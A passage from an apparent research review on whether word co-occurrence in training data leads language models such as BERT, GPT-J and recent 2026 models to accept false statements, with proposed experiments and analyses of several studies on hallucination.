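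The researchers should decide in advance what would count against COPEN's claim. It would be reasonable to say the claim fails for this kind of model if the pairings leave a clear association, the assertion corpus makes the models accept many more of the false statements, and the whole margin of error for the effect at 1,000 passages lies below 5 percentage points. An effect that small would account for less than a tenth of BERT's estimated false-positive rate of 55 per cent. If the pairings left no association, the claim would fail at an earlier step. If even the assertions made no difference, the test would be too insensitive to settle the question.

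The denial corpus would help to interpret a positive result. If training on "Lizards do not produce milk" made BERT more likely to accept that lizards produce milk, then the words appearing together would have affected BERT more than what the sentence says.

Pre-training the models would take a moderate amount of computing time. By a rough calculation, pre-training one model of the smaller BERT size for as long as Porada and colleagues did would take about 60 hours on an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI processor. Thirty models would take about 1,800 hours, a little under three times what Zhang and colleagues used for all their fine-tuning.

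A positive result would show that bare co-occurrence can make BERT accept false statements, but not that it caused the errors in COPEN. To test that, researchers would have to find the Wikipedia passages that best match the false statements BERT accepts, replace them with unrelated text of the same length, and retrain BERT. If it still accepted "Monuments are used for decoration" without the temple passage and others like it, the error would need another explanation.

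## Repeating the test on larger and newer models

Most of the COPEN results described so far come from base-size models, which are tiny by current standards. Researchers have since tested whether larger and newer models also follow word co-occurrence, but mostly using facts about named entities.

### COPEN's results by model size

Peng and colleagues also tested smaller and larger versions of three models on the CPJ task. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 69.5 per cent across four sizes of BERT and from 70.4 to 74.8 per cent across four sizes of GPT-2. T5 has the widest range of sizes, from about 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The last column of the table is for COPEN's similarity task, in which a model picks the most similar of 21 entities and choosing by word similarity usually gives a wrong answer.

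| T5 version | CPJ, zero-shot (best) | CPJ, linear classifier | CPJ, fine-tuned | Similarity task, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 53.2% | 66.6% | 71.9% | 11.5% |
| Base | 55.9% | 66.9% | 72.5% | 27.9% |
| Large | 52.4% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 32.3% |
| 3B | 49.4% | 69.5% | 76.4% | 41.2% |
| 11B | 49.9% | 66.6% | 78.6% | 43.7% |
| People | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 79.5% |

Making T5 about 180 times larger added 6.7 percentage points to its fine-tuned CPJ score. The linear classifier did no better with the largest version than with the smallest, and zero-shot accuracy stayed near chance. Peng and colleagues therefore question whether the fine-tuning gains reflect what the models learned in pre-training. A larger model may just be better at learning the task from the 3,274 training statements. They also trained the two largest versions differently. Full fine-tuning would have taken too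 much compute, so they used BitFit, which adjusts only a small set of parameters called bias terms.

The gain on the similarity task is much bigger. This suggests that larger fine-tuned models are less easily misled by word similarity, although they may simply have learned more about the entities.

Peng and colleagues do not report how the link between false positives and overlap scores changes with model size, and accuracy alone does not determine it. At 78.6 per cent accuracy, the largest T5 made about 1,018 errors. The test set contained roughly 2,159 false statements, so the model's false-positive rate could be anything from 0 to 47 per cent. The rate could also fall with size while errors come to depend more on overlap. For example, a model that accepts 10 per cent of low-overlap falsehoods and 50 per cent of high-overlap ones makes fewer errors than a model that accepts 45 and 65 per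 cent, but the gap between its two rates is 40 percentage points rather than 20.

### Counting words in GPT-J's training text

The fullest later test of co-occurrence is Kang and Choi's *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023). They tested three sizes of GPT-Neo and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. These models were all trained on the Pile, so Kang and Choi, unlike Peng and colleagues, could count words in the models' own training text. For each of about 29,500 facts covering 41 relations, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the object, such as Canada and Ottawa.

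Kang and Choi first tried answering the questions from these counts alone, by choosing whichever object shares the most documents with the subject. This was right about 60 per cent of the time, as good as GPT-J. But they made the task easier by limiting the choices to objects that are right answers for the same relation. For a question about a capital, this leaves only capitals and removes most of the large cities that could mislead a simple count.

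Models of every size were less accurate when the right answer appeared in a smaller share of the documents that mention the subject, and this remained true after fine-tuning. Kang and Choi found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though they had to use the Pile as a stand-in for OpenAI's undisclosed training data. Even facts in the fine-tuning examples were harder to learn if their subject and object rarely appeared in the same Pile document.

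When asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J answered Google instead of Nokia. Google appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, and Nokia in 1,744. In 38 per cent of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right one. The table divides the errors by how often the right answer appears in documents that mention the subject.

| Documents with the right answer (mean) | Documents with GPT-J's answer (mean) | Errors in which GPT-J's answer co-occurs more |
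|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
| 2% | 26% | 85% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |

The 95 per cent in the bottom row is partly automatic, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that co-occurrence misleads GPT-J about rare facts. If the right answer appears in only 1 per cent of the subject's documents, almost any wrong answer will appear in more. The zero in the top row is also automatic, because no word can appear in more than 100 per cent of the documents.

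Suppose a model's choice of wrong answers did not depend on how common the right answer was, and the share of documents containing each wrong answer was spread evenly between 0 and 60 per cent. The wrong answer would co-occur more than the right one in 38 per cent of errors if the right answer was in 37 per cent of the documents, and in 98 per cent of errors if the right answer was in 1 per cent. The last column would rise steeply even though the model chose its wrong answers in the same way throughout.

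GPT-J's wrong answers appear in a quarter or more of the subject's documents on average, which suggests some preference for words that co-occur with the subject. Confirming this would require the same figure for randomly chosen wrong answers of the right type, which Kang and Choi do not give. In the other 62 per cent of GPT-J's errors, a right answer co-occurred with the subject at least as often as the answer it gave, so co-occurrence counts alone do not explain those errors.

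Kang and Choi also tried to reduce the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. For each relation, they removed the 10, 30 or 50 per cent of facts whose answers co-occurred most strongly with their subjects. Compared with removing half the facts at random, removing the top half helped GPT-J learn the rare facts in the fine-tuning data but made it worse on common ones. It made almost no difference on new facts. GPT-J had evidently memorised more of the rare facts without learning to rely less on co-occurrence in general.

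A similar remedy might still work for COPEN despite this result. Rebalancing cannot teach a model a new fact that it failed to learn in pre-training, but a model that judges statements true or false might learn a general rule about how much weight to give associated words.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Co-occurrence can cause errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it "knowledge overshadowing" when one part of a question dominates another. In a later example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un. The country's name is so strongly associated with its leader that "singer" has too little effect on the answer.

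Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tested this by training models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. Each sequence has a shared part, a distinguishing part and an ending. In the training text, the sequences with ending A outnumber those with ending B by between 2 to 1 and 100 to 1. The test is how often a model gives ending A when the distinguishing part calls for B. Zhang and colleagues divide this by how often it correctly gives A, and call the result the relative hallucination rate, R. They found that

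R = α · log(P / P_c)

where P is the ratio of A sequences to B sequences, and α and P_c are constants fitted to the results. Multiplying the ratio by a fixed amount therefore always adds the same amount to R. If R were 20 per cent at 5 to 1 and 35 per cent at 25 to 1, it would be 50 per cent at 125 to 1. The line must flatten eventually, since a model cannot give the wrong ending more than 100 per cent of the time.

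This is causal evidence, because the researchers set the frequencies themselves. They also found that R rises with the logarithm of the model's size, so larger models made more of these errors relative to their correct answers. R also rises with the logarithm of the combined length of the shared and distinguishing parts divided by the length of the distinguishing part.

The length result is relevant to COPEN's swapped statements. "Reptiles raise their young on milk" shares five words with the true statement about mammals and differs in one, so its length ratio is 6. A ten-word property would make the ratio 11. If overshadowing also affects true-or-false judgements, models should accept long false statements more often than short ones. BM25's bias towards long statements would then be a more serious problem for COPEN's analysis.

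However, random token sequences are very different from English, and the models learned to complete sequences, not to judge them. Zhang and colleagues also found in OLMo that more frequent knowledge tended to overshadow less frequent knowledge.

### Associations between groups of words

COPEN's example concerns two words, but a statement contains many possible combinations of words, and any of them might affect a model's answer. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, extend pointwise mutual information from pairs of words to subsequences, which are groups of tokens that appear in a fixed order but not necessarily next to each other. For an input group s and an output group o, the association is

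Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in the output | s in the input) / P(o in the output) ]

In their example, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo has to complete a name starting with "El" that belongs to a successful singer born in New York. The right answer is Elvis Crespo, but the model tends towards Elton John, who was not born there. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the singer never watched *The Lion King*, "Elton John" became more likely, because he wrote songs for the film. The sentence gives no reason to choose him, but it contains words associated with him. Peng and colleagues proposed the same kind of effect for monuments and decoration, except that those words appear together in the training text, not in the prompt.

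Sun and colleagues add up the associations of all the groups in the input to predict which answer the model will give. If the associations for Elton John added up to 3.0 and those for Elvis Crespo to 2.2, and the two names were otherwise equally common, Elton John would be e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely as Elvis Crespo. The model makes a confident error when a wrong association is much stronger than the right one. If all the associations are close to zero, as with a very rare fact, its answer is close to a random guess.

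The sum is valid only if the groups are independent, which is unrealistic when groups such as "singer" and "singer ... El" share a word. Sun and colleagues present this part as intuition, not a rigorous proof. Their framework also covers many causes of hallucination, including false training text and unfamiliar questions, so finding a strong association doesn't show where it came from.

Their method for finding the responsible words may be more useful. They put a suspected group of words into many sentences and measure how often the same wrong output appears. For COPEN, a researcher could put "monuments" and "decoration" into many false statements and compare the acceptance rate with that for false statements containing "monuments" and a word as common as "decoration".

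### Invented concepts

Invented concepts are a useful test because no training passage can have described them. *PhantomBench* has 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". None of them appears in Dolma, a corpus of more than 2.6 trillion tokens. A model hallucinates if it gives information about one of them as though it were real.

The correlations between a name's plausibility and hallucination were again only about 0.2. The measure closest to co-occurrence is the similarity between the words in a name, calculated from word vectors. Its correlation with hallucination was 0.11 with one set of vectors and −0.03 with another. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation between concepts. These results are weak evidence against a large effect of co-occurrence, because vector similarity is only a rough guide to co-occurrence and the test used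 made-up names, not false statements about real concepts.

The type of question made a much bigger difference. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in 2026, hallucinated 6.3 per cent of the time when asked whether an invented term existed, and 41.6 per cent of the time when asked what the term meant. The existence question is more like the CPJ task, because the model only has to accept or reject a claim. A current model could therefore do well on CPJ and still invent properties of concepts when it writes freely.

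Larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. On questions about the meaning of invented terms, the hallucination rate of Alibaba's Qwen 3 fell from 22.8 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters to 8.0 per cent at 14 billion, then rose to 13.7 per cent at 32 billion. The rate for Meta's Llama 3 rose from 26.4 per cent at 8 billion to 50.9 per cent at 70 billion. These results also differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that performance on their artificial data worsened steadily with size.

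### Errors by models that have the relevant facts

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, without web search, make mistakes even when they can recall the facts they need. Each of 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The paper also used two separate questions to check whether the model can recall the relevant fact about each scientist.

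Error rates ranged from 2.5 per cent for Gemini to 37.2 per cent for DeepSeek without reasoning. Claude chose the wrong scientist 23.9 per cent of the time at its low thinking setting, and in 61 per cent of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, its error rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Without the profiles, its error rate at the high thinking setting was 6.2 per cent.

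The researchers attribute such errors to frequent associations in the training text, but one result counts against the simplest version of that explanation. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3 per cent of the questions, and every model made fewer errors on those. GPT-5.2 at its high thinking setting was wrong on 8.2 per cent of them and 13.5 per cent of the rest. The researchers suggest that the cause is a narrower association, such as one between a scientist and a particular award. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure how often any of these pairs appeared in the training text.

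Their mathematical model does not settle the question either. It shows that a frequent but misleading cue can outweigh a rarer, decisive one, but it assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change their relative weight, which guarantees the more frequent cue an advantage. The researchers expect this assumption to fail when the two cues have often appeared together in training, because a language model can then learn which one matters. If so, some kinds of co-occurrence would prevent errors.

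A second set of 500 questions covers everyday things, so it is closer to COPEN's concepts. In the paper's introductory example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On the 500 questions, the error rates were 3.6 per cent for Gemini, 8.8 per cent for GPT, 16.2 per cent for Claude and 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek. The misleading cues came from a collection of people's word associations, not from counts in a corpus. The results show that current models can follow an obvious association and ignore a stated requirement, but they do not show that co-occurrence in training created the association.

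### Errors without misleading text

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination without any appeal to misleading co-occurrence. They prove that a model trained only on true text will still make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. With at least 99 per cent probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ again measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20 per cent, N is 100 million and δ is zero. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the error rate must be at least 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18 per cent.

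This complements the co-occurrence hypothesis. The theorem gives a minimum number of errors but does not predict which wrong answer the model will give. If a model has to answer without having learned where someone was born, co-occurrence may make London a more likely answer than Detroit.

Both explanations can account for some of the same evidence. Kang and Choi found that models are less accurate when a subject and its object rarely appear together. Kalai and colleagues' account also predicts low accuracy on rare facts, even if co-occurrence with the subject has no effect on which wrong answer a model chooses. Only the choice of wrong answer can distinguish the explanations, and Kang and Choi don't compare the models' choices with random wrong answers.

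The birthday theorem also has little bearing on concepts. Whether reptiles produce milk is not an arbitrary fact, since a model can infer it from what it has learned about reptiles and mammals. A more relevant result from Kalai and colleagues is that a model must make errors if its design prevents it from using the information that separates right from wrong. For example, an older kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot tell whether "out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time when both are equally likely.

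A method that judged statements only by word co-occurrence would have a similar limit. "Lizards eat insects" and "Insects eat lizards" contain the same words, so it would have to label both true or both false and get one wrong. BERT and its successors can use word order, so their design does not make this error unavoidable. If they make it, it is probably because they learned in training to rely too much on co-occurrence.

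Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucinations persist after later training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. This cannot explain BERT's errors, because BERT could not answer "I don't know", but it would affect a test of newer models.

### Rerunning COPEN's analysis

None of these studies repeats COPEN's analysis on a current model. *KoLA* reuses the CPJ task but reports only accuracy. The evidence on newer models concerns named entities, invented terms and practical choices, so it does not show whether co-occurrence makes a current model more likely to accept "Monuments are used for decoration."

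A rerun should use a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3. It should also use new statements, because COPEN's published ones may be in current models' training data. Claude's results suggest testing each model with and without extended reasoning, which might correct a first answer based on association. Researchers could also allow "I don't know" as an answer and state the penalty for a wrong one, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one gains 1, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent confident.

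Labels would need more care than they did in 2022. A current model might accept only 4 per cent of the statements labelled false. If 2 per cent of the statements labelled false were actually true and the model accepted them all, half of its apparent errors would be correct answers. True statements mislabelled as false tend to have high overlap scores, so a few of them could create the correlation the test is meant to detect.
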